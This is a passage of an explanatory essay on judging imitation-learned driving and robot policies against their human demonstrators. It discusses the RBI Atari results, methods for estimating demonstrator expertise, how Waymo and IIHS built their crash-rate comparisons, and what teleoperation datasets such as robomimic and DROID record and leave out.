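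The Atari test used demonstrations that Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues collected from human volunteers playing in a web browser (*The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset*, 2017). Sarafian and colleagues used about 1,000 episodes for each of four games and compared RBI with three alternatives. The first was the total-variation limit. The second was a single step of PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that stops rewarding increases in an action's probability beyond a certain ratio but lets the probability of other actions fall to zero. The third was DQfD, which learns Q-values from demonstrations and adds a penalty to keep the demonstrated actions ranked highest. The numbers after RBI are its lower and upper limits.

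| Player | Ms. Pac-Man | Q*bert | Montezuma's Revenge | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (average) | 3,024 | 3,401 | 1,436 | 634 |
| Clone | 1,519 | 8,562 | 1,761 | 678 |
| RBI (0.5, 1.5) | 1,550 | 12,123 | 2,379 | 709 |
| RBI (0.25, 1.75) | 1,638 | 13,254 | 2,431 | 682 |
| RBI (0, 2) | 1,565 | 14,494 | 473 | 675 |
| Total variation (0.25) | 1,352 | 5,089 | 390 | 573 |
| PPO (0.5) | 1,528 | 14,089 | 388 | 547 |
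| DQfD | 83 | 1,404 | 1,315 | 402 |

RBI with limits of 0.5 and 1.5 beat the clone in all four games, while total variation and DQfD never did. DQfD scored 83 points in Ms. Pac-Man, below the 211 that Kurin and colleagues measured for random play. The first version of the RBI paper reports that the method also raised the 25th percentile of scores, so the weaker games improved along with the average.

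The Ms. Pac-Man column, however, matters most for a claim about human demonstrators. The clone scored 1,519, about half the human average of 3,024. RBI raised this to 1,550, closing 2% of the gap, and the best setting closed 8%. A company that used the clone as its baseline could truthfully report an improvement even though its policy was still far worse than the people it learned from. In Simão and colleagues' split of the comparison, the step from the people to the clone lost 1,505 points, and the step from the clone to the new policy regained 31. RBI limits the error only in the second step.

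The choice of limits is another weakness. Sarafian and colleagues recommend 0.5 and 1.5 as the best overall, but 0.25 and 1.75 also beat the clone in every game and scored higher than the recommended limits in three of the four. Widening the limits further, to 0 and 2, cut the score in Montezuma's Revenge from 2,431 to 473. The researchers discovered this by letting the policies play. Testing limits this way on a road would mean driving with limits that might be too wide, which a proof before operation is supposed to prevent.

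RBI also takes only one improvement step from a fixed dataset. When Sarafian and colleagues tried to evaluate the improved policy from the same records and improve it again, the policy's score fell. π*0.6, which also relies on estimated advantages, keeps learning from new robot runs, so its success doesn't show that a fixed set of human records is enough.

### Why did the clone beat the people at Q*bert?

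The clone scored two and a half times the human average in Q*bert before any improvement step. Sarafian and colleagues attribute this to the extra weight of long episodes, but that explanation conflicts with the earlier result that an exact copy only equals the average.

If the extra weight of long episodes more than doubled the score in Q*bert, it should also have helped in Ms. Pac-Man, where the clone scored half the human average. The better-scoring half of episodes supplied 73% of the recorded frames in both games, according to *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki, 2020). The top 5% of episodes supplied 18% of the frames in Q*bert and 13% in Ms. Pac-Man. That difference seems too small to account for such different results, though the games also differ in how hard they are to copy.

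The human average may be too low. Kurin and colleagues saved a game when it ended or when the player closed the browser window. If every player would have reached 8,000 points but half quit at 1,000, the recorded average would be 4,500. A perfect copy of the players that never quits would score 8,000 without playing any better. The clone may also have reacted faster than the players, because Sarafian and colleagues trained it to predict what a player would do a tenth of a second later, to correct for the delay between seeing something and pressing a key.

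Both effects could be present in all four games, so they don't explain why Q*bert stands out. Comparing the clone only with finished human games, and then retraining it without the time shift, would show how much each effect contributes. Until someone does this, the Q*bert result is weak evidence that a clone of an ordinary crowd can be expected to beat it.

### Telling the people apart

RBI doesn't need to know who made each recording. This suits anonymous data, but it means that a reckless driver's records count as much as a careful one's until the rewards show the difference. Other methods try to separate the good demonstrators from the bad, and they need more information to do so:

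| Approach | Information needed | Standard it could meet |
|---|---|---|
| Limited improvement on the average (RBI) | Rewards | Average demonstrator, if the clone is accurate |
| Keeping the best episodes | A score for each episode | Above average, if scores reflect skill |
| Estimating expertise | Who made each recording | Best demonstrator, if mistakes are scattered |
| Following the best person in each state | Each person's value in each state | Every demonstrator, situation by situation |

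The simplest way is to train only on the best episodes. When Kurin and colleagues trained a variant of DQfD on the top 5% of Q*bert games instead of all of them, its score rose from 146 to 545. In Ms. Pac-Man it rose from 250 to 418. Both scores were still poor, but they came from a small fraction of the data.

Crashes are a much less informative score than points in a game. Suppose ordinary drivers cause four injury crashes per million miles, dangerous drivers cause eight, and each driver records 50,000 miles. A filter that removes every driver with an injury crash leaves 82% of the ordinary drivers and 67% of the dangerous ones. Filtering on more frequent events, such as harsh braking, would separate the two groups better if those events predict crashes.

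#### Estimating expertise

*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) presents ILEED, a method that learns a policy while estimating each demonstrator's expertise. Expertise can vary from state to state, so one person can be an expert on motorways and a novice in car parks. In the paper's experiments, ILEED learned better policies than ordinary imitation methods and estimated the demonstrators' expertise accurately.

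A simpler calculation shows how to estimate demonstrators' skill without knowing the right answers. Three demonstrators independently choose between two actions. Fay chooses correctly 90% of the time, and Gus and Hana each do so 60% of the time. Fay then agrees with each of the others in 58% of cases, while Gus and Hana agree with each other in 52%. If all three are better than chance, we can work out their accuracies from these agreement rates alone. Knowing the accuracies helps because a policy that follows Fay is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a majority vote and 70% for a clone of all three.

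The calculation fails if people make the same mistakes. If Gus and Hana always roll through a stop line and Fay always stops, Gus and Hana agree with each other and Fay looks like the bad driver. ILEED probably has a similar weakness, since it describes each person's expertise in a state with a single number and treats departures from good behaviour as noise. The ILEED paper lists other kinds of mistakes as future work. It also does not settle how the estimates relate to true expertise when that expertise varies between states, as it does on real roads.

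#### Following the best person in each state

*Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) sets a higher target, the *max-aggregated baseline*, which is the value of the best oracle in each state. An *oracle* is any policy available to learn from. In the earlier example, a policy that drives like Ana by day and like Ben at night causes 1.5 crashes per million miles overall, fewer than either driver, and meets the strictest of the five standards.

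Switching between people in this way can't do worse than any of them, as long as their values are known exactly. Let Vᵏ(s) be person k's expected return from state s, and suppose k is the best person in that state. Then

Vᵏ(s) = E[r + γVᵏ(s′)] ≤ E[r + γ max_j Vʲ(s′)].

Following demonstrator k for one step and then handing over to whoever is best in the next state is at least as good as following k throughout. Repeating the argument at every step gives the result.

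The paper's algorithm, MAMBA, learns these values by interacting with the environment. On a road, this has the same drawback as DAgger, because an unproven policy has to drive into a situation before a demonstrator takes over to show how well they do from there. According to *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023), MAMBA also needs a lot of data. A successor called MAPS needs less because it chooses which oracle to learn from next, but both methods do badly if the oracles are poor. The 2023 paper's algorithm, RPI, adds the policy being trained to the set of oracles, so that the policy can keep improving by itself where none of the others is good.

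#### Doing the same from recordings

An offline version would have to estimate each person's value from records alone. It could still pool part of the data, because a given action has the same effect on the road whoever is driving. Engineers could estimate one model of the road from everyone's records, clone each person's driving separately, and calculate each clone's value in the shared model. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* shares records between experts in a related way.

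Each person's clone would still depend on that person's own records, so a driver with only a few trips could have a clone much worse than the driver. Picking the highest of many estimates also tends to select one that is too high by chance. If 100 people are equally good and their estimated values have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate will on average be 2.5 standard errors too high. A guarantee that the policy is no worse than any demonstrator has to allow for this. Dividing the permitted error probability among 1,000 drivers adds a fairly small burden, since it raises the term ln(1/δ) in the bounds from 3.0 to 9.9 for δ = 0.05. Measuring 1,000 drivers individually is a much larger burden.

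The number of demonstrators therefore affects which standard is realistic. A robot company with thousands of episodes from each of five operators could reasonably try to match whichever of them is best at each part of the task. A car company with a few trips from each of a million owners can estimate the owners' average skill much more accurately than it can identify the best drivers.

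## What is hard about collecting statistics from human drivers?

To show that a driving policy is no worse than human drivers, researchers need two sets of statistics. They train the policy on logs of what drivers did in each situation, and they compare it with human drivers using rates of harm, such as injury crashes per million miles.

Driving logs and crash rates usually describe different people. Logs come from a company's test drivers or from customers who own its cars, while crash rates come from police records covering everyone who drives in an area. Proving that a policy is no worse than the drivers in its logs therefore doesn't prove that it is no worse than the local public.

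A company with many customers could narrow this gap by measuring its customers' crash rate directly. Connected cars can register their own airbag deployments without anyone having to report them. Waymo estimates the human rate in the cities where it operates at 1.06 vehicles with a deployed airbag per million miles. At that rate, 100,000 cars each driven 10,000 miles would produce about 1,060 cases in a year, enough to estimate the rate to within about 6%. Fifty test drivers covering 20,000 miles each would produce about one case.

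### Why driving logs leave gaps

According to Sonmez and colleagues, nuPlan, a public dataset for training and testing driving policies, holds 1,282 hours of driving from four cities, or about 26,000 miles at an average of 20 miles per hour. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4.06 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles of human driving on non-freeway roads in four US urban areas. At that rate, a dataset of nuPlan's size would contain 0.1 crashes on average, and collecting 100 would take about 1.2 million hours of driving. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng call this problem the "curse of rarity".

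Individual drivers provide even less evidence. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would have one such crash every 25 years on average, so we can learn almost nothing about their crash risk from a year of their driving.

Driving logs also lack rewards. The Atari records contained a score, but a driving log contains positions, speeds and control inputs, which engineers have to write a rule to turn into rewards. Collisions and delays are fairly easy to score, but a turn that forces someone else to brake is harder. If a turn causes a crash further back, the recording car may be out of range before it happens, and the dangerous turn would then look like a good one in the log.

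Companies often can't keep everything their cars record, so they may use triggers such as hard braking to choose which clips to save. Suppose drivers pull out at a junction 10,000 times, and 10 of these turns end in hard braking. The cars save all 10, plus a random 1% of the rest, or about 100 clips. In the saved data, pulling out leads to hard braking 9% of the time instead of 0.1%. Engineers can correct this by counting each ordinary clip 100 times, if they know how the clips were selected. If the cars saved only the hard-braking clips, no weighting could recover the true rate. The data would also omit any driver who pulled out in front of a cyclist without noticing and so never braked.

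Methods such as ILEED need each recording labeled with its driver, but a car's serial number doesn't identify which member of a household was driving. Adding the driver's identity makes the log personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for processing such data and limits how long a company may keep it in identifiable form. If the company relies on consent, the logs cover only people who agreed to share them, and they may drive differently from those who refused.

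### Learning from the cars nearby

A recording car also tracks the vehicles around it, and Sonmez and colleagues use some of them as extra demonstrators. Their method recalculates the scene from the other vehicle's position and treats its path as the action to copy. The vehicle has to stay on the drivable area, within 50 metres of the recording car, and in view throughout the clip. The method picks at random among the vehicles that qualify, weighting each by exp(h/τ), where h is the total change in the vehicle's heading, in radians, and τ controls how strongly the method favours turning. With τ = 0.5, a car that turned through a right angle is 23 times as likely to be picked as one that went straight.

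The researchers tested the resulting policies in a simulator on difficult nuPlan scenarios and scored them out of 100. With 10,000 training scenarios, adding at most one nearby vehicle to each raised the overall score from 62 to 72, and the score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 84 to 91. With 100,000 scenarios, both scores rose by only about 2.5 points. With 1,000 scenarios, choosing the extra vehicle without favouring turns lowered the overall score from 59 to 50. The simulated traffic did not react to the policy, so these results are weak evidence about crashes on a road.

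Nearby drivers belong to the local public, so including them makes the training data more representative of the population that crash rates describe. But each of them appears in the log only briefly, and Sonmez and colleagues acknowledge that some may drive unsafely. Giving turns more weight doesn't select for safe driving either, and an emergency stop in a straight line gets the lowest possible weight. The recording car's sensors may also miss a cyclist that the other driver was responding to, which makes hidden reasons for actions a bigger problem.

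### Building a human crash rate

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. Analysts have to match both the crashes and the miles to the driving that the automated car does.

The definition of a crash can reverse the result of comparing automated cars with human drivers. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes of automated cars, and until June 2025 it covered even minor contact. Drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a threshold, often $1,000. Teoh and colleagues therefore read every incident description to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents on public roads from 2021 to 2024, over about 50 million miles. The next table shows how the comparison with the human rate of 4.06 depends on which incidents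 count.

| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |
| Clearly or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.3 | 68% lower |
| All | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |

The study uses the middle row. The bottom row compares every scrape of a Waymo car with only the human crashes that police recorded. The same mismatch probably contributed to a 2018 claim by Banerjee and others that automated cars were 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), the claim rested on 42 collision reports from California, which required reports of any damage, however small. A 2017 study by Teoh and Kidd, which filtered out minor incidents, found that Google's cars crashed 64% less often than human drivers.

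Analysts also have to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Waymo cites national figures for 2022 of 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look 78% worse if its count were compared with the national rate of crashes.

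The next step is to match the roads that the human drivers and the self-driving cars used. Waymo's human benchmark comes from Scanlon and colleagues (2024), who used police crash records and state estimates of miles driven. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) aligns it with the vehicle types, road types and locations of Waymo's driving. The benchmark leaves out freeways, so the comparison covers only surface streets.

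Location matters within a city too. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving in the centre and has 4 crashes per million miles looks 43% worse than that average. But human drivers with the fleet's mix of locations would average 5.2, so the fleet's crash rate is 23% lower than theirs. Waymo makes this adjustment with a method by Chen and colleagues, which weights the human crash rate in each small area by the miles that Waymo drives there.

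Waymo can't adjust for time of day in the same way, because its mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison is biased against robotaxis if they do a larger share of their driving at those hours than other cars do.

Missing mileage data also makes it hard to measure the crash rate of careful drivers separately. Police reports may record that a driver was drunk or distracted, but nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition. Excluding distracted drivers who account for 10% of crashes would lower the crash rate by 9% if they drove 1% of all miles, but would not change it if they drove 10%. Waymo gives this lack of data as a reason for using all local drivers as its benchmark, even though the comparison under the British draft principles would be with unimpaired and undistracted drivers.

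### Crashes that never reach the police

*The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 31.9% of US injury crashes and 59.7% of crashes with only property damage do not appear in police records. Waymo cites this work for two different property-damage figures, 60% and 69.7%. The second is probably a typing error. To correct for unreported crashes, the recorded rate is divided by the share of crashes that police record. This multiplies the human property-damage crash rate by 2.5 if 59.7% of crashes are unreported, and by 3.3 if 69.7% are. Waymo's injury comparison uses the injury figure, so the discrepancy doesn't affect it.

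Even the correct figures are uncertain. They rely partly on a survey in 2009 and 2010 of about 2,300 households in which the respondent had recently been in a crash. In that survey, 35.8% of vehicles damaged without injury to their occupants went unreported to the police. Insurance records contained far more claims than the survey implied, and using them raised the estimate to 59.7%. For injuries, Blincoe and colleagues multiplied the earlier unreported rates by 1.51 to include other people in the respondent's vehicle. They had no details of those people's injuries, so they assumed the injuries resembled the respondents' own.

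Waymo's result on injuries doesn't depend heavily on this correction. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the corrected human benchmark of 3.77. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. Waymo does not correct the benchmark for serious injuries, but this probably makes little difference. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that about a third of minor injuries go unreported, but only 6% of serious ones and none of the most severe.

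Teoh and colleagues instead account for under-reporting by removing Waymo crashes that people would probably not have reported. This avoids the old survey but relies on judgement. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and they settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the federal data for all companies, and found them in 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42% of those possibly reportable and 68% of those clearly reportable. The researchers consider their method conservative because police were apparently absent from many of the crashes they kept in Waymo's count.

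### Are Waymo's crashes down by 95% or 68%?

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its human benchmark. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which summarises the study by Teoh and colleagues, gives a 68% reduction.

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
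| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer | No separate figure |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with any airbag deployment | 82% fewer | No separate figure |
| Police-reportable crashes | Not a headline figure | 68% fewer |

Most of the gap between 95% and 68% comes from comparing different outcomes. For injury crashes, the two sources give almost the same percentage difference, because the Waymo and human rates are both about two and a half times as high in Waymo's comparison as in the IIHS study. Waymo counts every alleged injury and raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes, which gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo against 3.77 for human drivers. The IIHS study leaves out Waymo's less reportable injuries and doesn't correct the human rate, which gives 0.28 against 1.49.

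The 95% figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo's numbers imply that its cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had 58. If the human benchmark is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%. Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time, and each such case that turned out to be serious would lower the reduction by nearly two percentage points.

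#### San Francisco and Austin

In San Francisco, the IIHS study found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, its largest such reduction in any city. Part of the difference comes from the area used for the human rate. Waymo's cars operated roughly within San Francisco County during the study, but the study's human rate covers the whole urbanized area, including Oakland. The study's human injury rate is about 1.3 per million miles, compared with 6.7 in Waymo's location-weighted benchmark. Waymo's benchmark would still be about 4.6 without the correction for under-reporting.

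Streetsblog SF's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also have affected the result. The study's counts support this, because human drivers in the San Francisco area had 1.1 recorded crashes without injury per million miles, about half the 2.3 in Los Angeles, although their injury rate was only about a quarter lower. Both areas have the same $1,000 reporting threshold, so police around San Francisco may be recording fewer minor crashes. The researchers judged Waymo's crashes by what a reasonable person would report, wherever they happened. Both explanations suggest that 35% understates the reduction.

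Phoenix may have the opposite bias. Arizona's reporting threshold was $300, which puts more minor human crashes in the records and makes Waymo's 76% reduction there look larger.

Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate according to the IIHS announcement, and 3% higher according to the study's text. The difference comes from rounding the two rates before comparing them. Neither figure is reliable evidence of a difference between Waymo and human drivers, because Waymo had only 2 crashes in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 87% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high.

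#### Empty seats and newer cars

A driverless car often travels empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that 66% of crashes with human drivers caused an injury, compared with 28% for driverless cars overall and 44% for driverless cars with someone aboard. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars, although trips with passengers may also differ in route, time and speed.

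Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes did. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain most of the improvement. Having fewer people at risk is also a benefit, unless empty trips add enough traffic to cancel it.

Waymo's cars are newer than the average car, so some of their advantage could come from the risk subsidy that Koopman and Widen describe. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re tested this using insurance claims from 25 million miles of Waymo driving. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all human-driven vehicles, and 86% and 90% fewer than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer equipment therefore seems to explain only a small part of the difference, though owners of newer cars may also drive differently.

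The IIHS study is independent of Waymo, but it uses mileage that Waymo supplied and crash descriptions that Waymo wrote. A test by Jang shows how much such descriptions can influence the result. Structured data on the point of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but a language model that read the companies' descriptions identified only 7 of them.

### Companies that publish no mileage

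Researchers can't compute a company's crash rate if it doesn't disclose its mileage. The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and Waymo is the only one that publishes detailed driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 10 clearly or possibly reportable crashes involving cars from Zoox, another robotaxi company. If those cars had driven 1 million miles in the period, their crash rate would be two and a half times the human average. If they had driven 10 million, their rate would be 75% below the average.

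A single mileage total, such as the million unsupervised miles Tesla claims, isn't enough for a good comparison. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and location, and separately for driverless and supervised operation.

Without mileage, researchers can still compare the mix of crashes. Jang used a language model to classify the companies' crash descriptions by type, and compared the results with a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. The single-vehicle result is more secure, because Jang could confirm the model's classifications with structured data. Jang had no such check for turns across another vehicle's path, and some indirect tests could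 not rule out classification errors as the explanation for the lower share.

A smaller share of crashes doesn't imply a lower rate per mile. If 20% of human drivers' crashes and 5% of a company's crashes involve only one vehicle, but the company's cars crash four times as often per mile, then both have the same number of single-vehicle crashes per mile.

Even selecting the driverless crashes can go wrong, because companies record the operator differently. When a car has no driver, Waymo enters "None" as the operator type, while Cruise, a robotaxi company that ended driverless operations in 2023, entered a remote operator. Within Jang's study period, a search for "None" finds 456 incidents, 455 of them Waymo's. Including remote operators raises the total to 576, but 79% are still Waymo's, and a person may have been controlling some of the added cars remotely at the time.

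Towing is a poor measure of severity for similar reasons. Companies tow automated cars that can't resume driving by themselves, even if the damage is slight. In Jang's full dataset, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. When Jang counted any crash with a tow as serious, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. No reversing crashes remained in the sample when only tows of the other vehicle counted.

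Researchers can also count who hit whom. In the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found that driverless cars ran into another vehicle 0.12 times as often as another vehicle ran into them, while for human drivers the ratio is 1. Abrupt braking could also lower this ratio by causing more drivers to hit the car from behind. Waymo's mileage helps to rule this out, because Teoh and colleagues estimate that other vehicles rear-ended its cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though the margin of error just includes no difference. For the other companies combined, Jang's ratio is 0.14 (confidence interval 0 to 0.45), but without their mileage nobody can tell whether abrupt braking helped lower it.

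## What is hard about collecting statistics from robot teleoperators?

Nobody keeps public records of how often people drop a cup or tear a carton, so a robot company has no equivalent of the police crash data that car companies use. It has to measure its own operators, usually in the same sessions that produce its training data. In one way this is easier than measuring drivers, because failures are common. An operator who fails one attempt in four makes about 25 mistakes in 100 attempts, while an average driver would need six centuries to have 25 police-reported crashes. If the operator's attempts are independent, the standard error of the success rate after 100 attempts is about 4 percentage points.

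Laboratories run teleoperation sessions to train policies, and a good training set can be a poor record of how well people do the task. Research increasingly depends on such data. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 learning methods for multi-fingered robot hands. Of the 34 methods from 2025, 22 learn from human demonstrations. In 2023, 4 methods learned from demonstrations and 13 were trained in simulation.

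### What the interface records and loses

| Interface | What the operator does | Typical log | Typical losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader arm | Moves a second arm by hand, and the robot's joints copy it | Joint angles of both arms, camera images | The feel of contact, unless motors push back on the operator's hand |
| Virtual-reality controller or phone | Moves a tracked device, and the robot's gripper follows it | Gripper and joint positions, camera images | The feel of contact, and any sense of how close the joints are to their limits |
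| Hand-held gripper | Does the task directly, with a tool shaped like the robot's gripper | Path of the tool, images from a camera mounted on it | Views from outside, and the limits of the robot's own arm |

A typical log of a teleoperated robot leaves out force and touch. One example is DROID, a large public dataset that Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) describe in *DROID*. People control a robot arm with the hand controllers of a virtual-reality headset, and the system stores images from three stereo cameras and the positions and velocities of the joints and gripper fifteen times a second. A gripper recorded as closed may be holding a mug firmly or letting it slip, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physical AI* that gripper closure alone doesn't confirm a secure grasp.

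A person using a hand-held gripper feels the contact, but through a human arm. Khazatsky and colleagues point out that the difference between the human's body and the robot's can cause trouble when the robot repeats the movement. Abuelsamen similarly notes that when a robot hand tracks a human one, the recorded motion was never physically feasible for the robot. The robot may therefore be unable to match a person's success rate with a hand-held tool, however good its policy is.

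The log also omits what the operator sees directly, so an operator working beside the robot may act for reasons the log doesn't show, just as the drivers did when they could see the cyclist at the junction.

### How much skill does the interface cost?

Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2018) measured how task time varied with the control interface in *RoboTurk*, a platform on which remote workers control simulated robot arms by moving a phone while watching a video stream. The phone vibrates when the arm touches something, which is the only touch feedback the worker gets. Eight students sorted objects into bins with four interfaces. They took 79 seconds on average with a virtual-reality controller, 90 with the phone, 113 with a 3D mouse and 151 with a keyboard. The difference between the phone and the virtual-reality controller was not statistically significant.

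The same students took nearly twice as long with a keyboard as with the virtual-reality controller. A policy that took 100 seconds would be faster than they were with the keyboard but slower than they were with the controller, so "no worse than the operators" means little without stating which interface they used.

Delay lowers performance as well. Suppose video takes 120 milliseconds to reach the operator and commands take as long to return. A gripper moving at 20 centimetres a second travels almost 5 centimetres before any correction can arrive, even if the operator reacts instantly. At 2 centimetres a second, it travels about 5 millimetres. Sensible operators therefore slow down, or move a little and wait. A clone learns this caution from the recordings even if it runs on the robot itself, where there is almost no delay.

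In the RoboTurk study, adding a simulated delay of this size made no significant difference to completion times. But in a test over a real network, users in California took on average 28 seconds longer to sort the objects, and 24 seconds longer on an assembly task, when the simulated arms ran in a data centre in China than when they ran in one in Oregon.

### Six operators and one experienced operator

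*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced robomimic, a set of demonstrations and tests that is the best-known comparison of operators. Six people controlled simulated arms through RoboTurk, from up to several thousand miles away. The researchers classed two of them as "better", two as "okay" and two as "worse". For each task, the six recorded 50 demonstrations each, or 300 in total, and one experienced operator recorded 200 for comparison.

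The next table shows the success rates of clones on two tasks, putting a can in a bin and fitting a square nut onto a peg. The clones were given the exact positions of the objects. Those "with memory" used a recurrent network, which takes into account recent steps as well as the present one.

| Training data | Can, no memory | Can, with memory | Nut, no memory | Nut, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
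| One experienced operator (200) | 95% | 100% | 79% | 84% |
| All six operators (300) | 86% | 100% | 53% | 78% |
| Better pair (100) | 83% | 99% | 59% | 66% |
| Okay pair (100) | 72% | 95% | 27% | 45% |
| Worse pair (100) | 57% | 92% | 22% | 39% |
| Better and worse pairs (200) | 76% | 100% | 47% | 73% |

Lifting a cube was so easy that every clone succeeded every time, whether it learned from one operator or six. The hardest task with mixed data was handing a hammer from one robot arm to the other, which takes two operators at once. Clones with memory succeeded 71% of the time after learning from an experienced pair and 65% after learning from mixed pairs. With camera images as input, the rates were 72% and 42%.

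On the nut task, 300 mixed demonstrations were worse training data than 200 from one good operator, probably because they contained mistakes and conflicting styles. Giving the policy memory recovers much of the loss, perhaps because recent movements help indicate which style the demonstrator was following.

None of these percentages is an operator's success rate. Mandlekar and colleagues used the length of the demonstrations as a proxy for skill. On the nut task, demonstrations averaged 185 steps for the better pair of operators, 265 for the okay pair and 357 for the worse pair. Length doesn't show how often each person dropped the nut, so nobody can tell from these numbers whether a clone that succeeds 78% of the time is better or worse than the six people it copied.

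The clones' reported success rates are also somewhat inflated. The researchers tested each clone at 40 points during training, with 50 runs each time, and reported the best result. If a clone's true success rate were 75% throughout, its best result would average about 87%. Without test runs, a company would have to choose the version by its prediction error on held-out recordings, and choosing this way gave success rates 10% to 100% lower in relative terms.

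### When a new operator makes the policy worse

Adding demonstrations from another operator can make a policy worse. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) trained a policy on 50 demonstrations of a nut-assembly task by a proficient operator, and it succeeded 39% of the time. Adding 50 more from the same operator raised the success rate to 54%, but adding 50 from a different operator instead lowered it to 27%. In a task of putting a hammer in a drawer, adding only five demonstrations from another operator cut the success rate from 25% to 4%.

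To address this, they measure how compatible a new demonstration is with the existing policy, which consists of five networks trained on the same data. When the networks agree, an action far from their prediction counts as incompatible. When they disagree, the situation is unfamiliar and any action counts as compatible. Filtering with this measure raised the 27% to 37%, still slightly below the result with no added data, and brought no improvement for the operator who had caused the fall to 4%.

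Showing people the measure while they recorded worked better. In one test, a real robot arm had to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. A policy trained on the first operator's 15 demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time. Four other people then added five demonstrations each, with a separate policy trained for each person. The average success rate fell to 30% without this guidance and rose to 85% with it. All four recorded their unguided demonstrations first, so practice may explain part of the gain. In a simulated test with 16 people, Gandhi and colleagues ruled out that explanation by assigning participants to the two conditions at random. The success rate was 16% with guidance and 10% without, compared with 13% for the original policy.

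With guidance, everyone learns to work like the first operator. Gandhi and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that this person's preferences are correct. Any bad habit of the first operator would spread to everyone who followed, and the data would contain less evidence of what other people do when nobody corrects them.

Khazatsky and colleagues took the opposite approach with DROID and collected as much variety as possible. Fifty people at 13 institutions recorded 76,000 successful episodes of 86 tasks in 564 scenes. Khazatsky and colleagues found that training with DROID improved policies by 20% on average compared with earlier large datasets. However, Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, report that the developers of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, gave DROID much less weight because it hurt performance.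 Hejna and colleagues mention too little supervision of the operators as one possible reason.

### Ninety successes out of how many?

If operators make 120 attempts, fail 30 times and delete the failures, the dataset holds only the 90 successes. Their success rate looks like 100%, but it was 75%. A policy that succeeds 85% of the time would then seem worse than the operators when it is better.

Researchers often delete failed demonstrations because a clone is supposed to learn from good examples. RoboTurk's operators recorded 3,224 demonstrations, and the researchers kept only the 2,218 successes, or 69%. (The paper's counts for the two tasks add up to 2,318, which would make it 72%.) DROID's researchers also released about 16,000 further episodes that the collectors had marked as unsuccessful, so readers can calculate that the collectors succeeded about 83% of the time by their own judgement.

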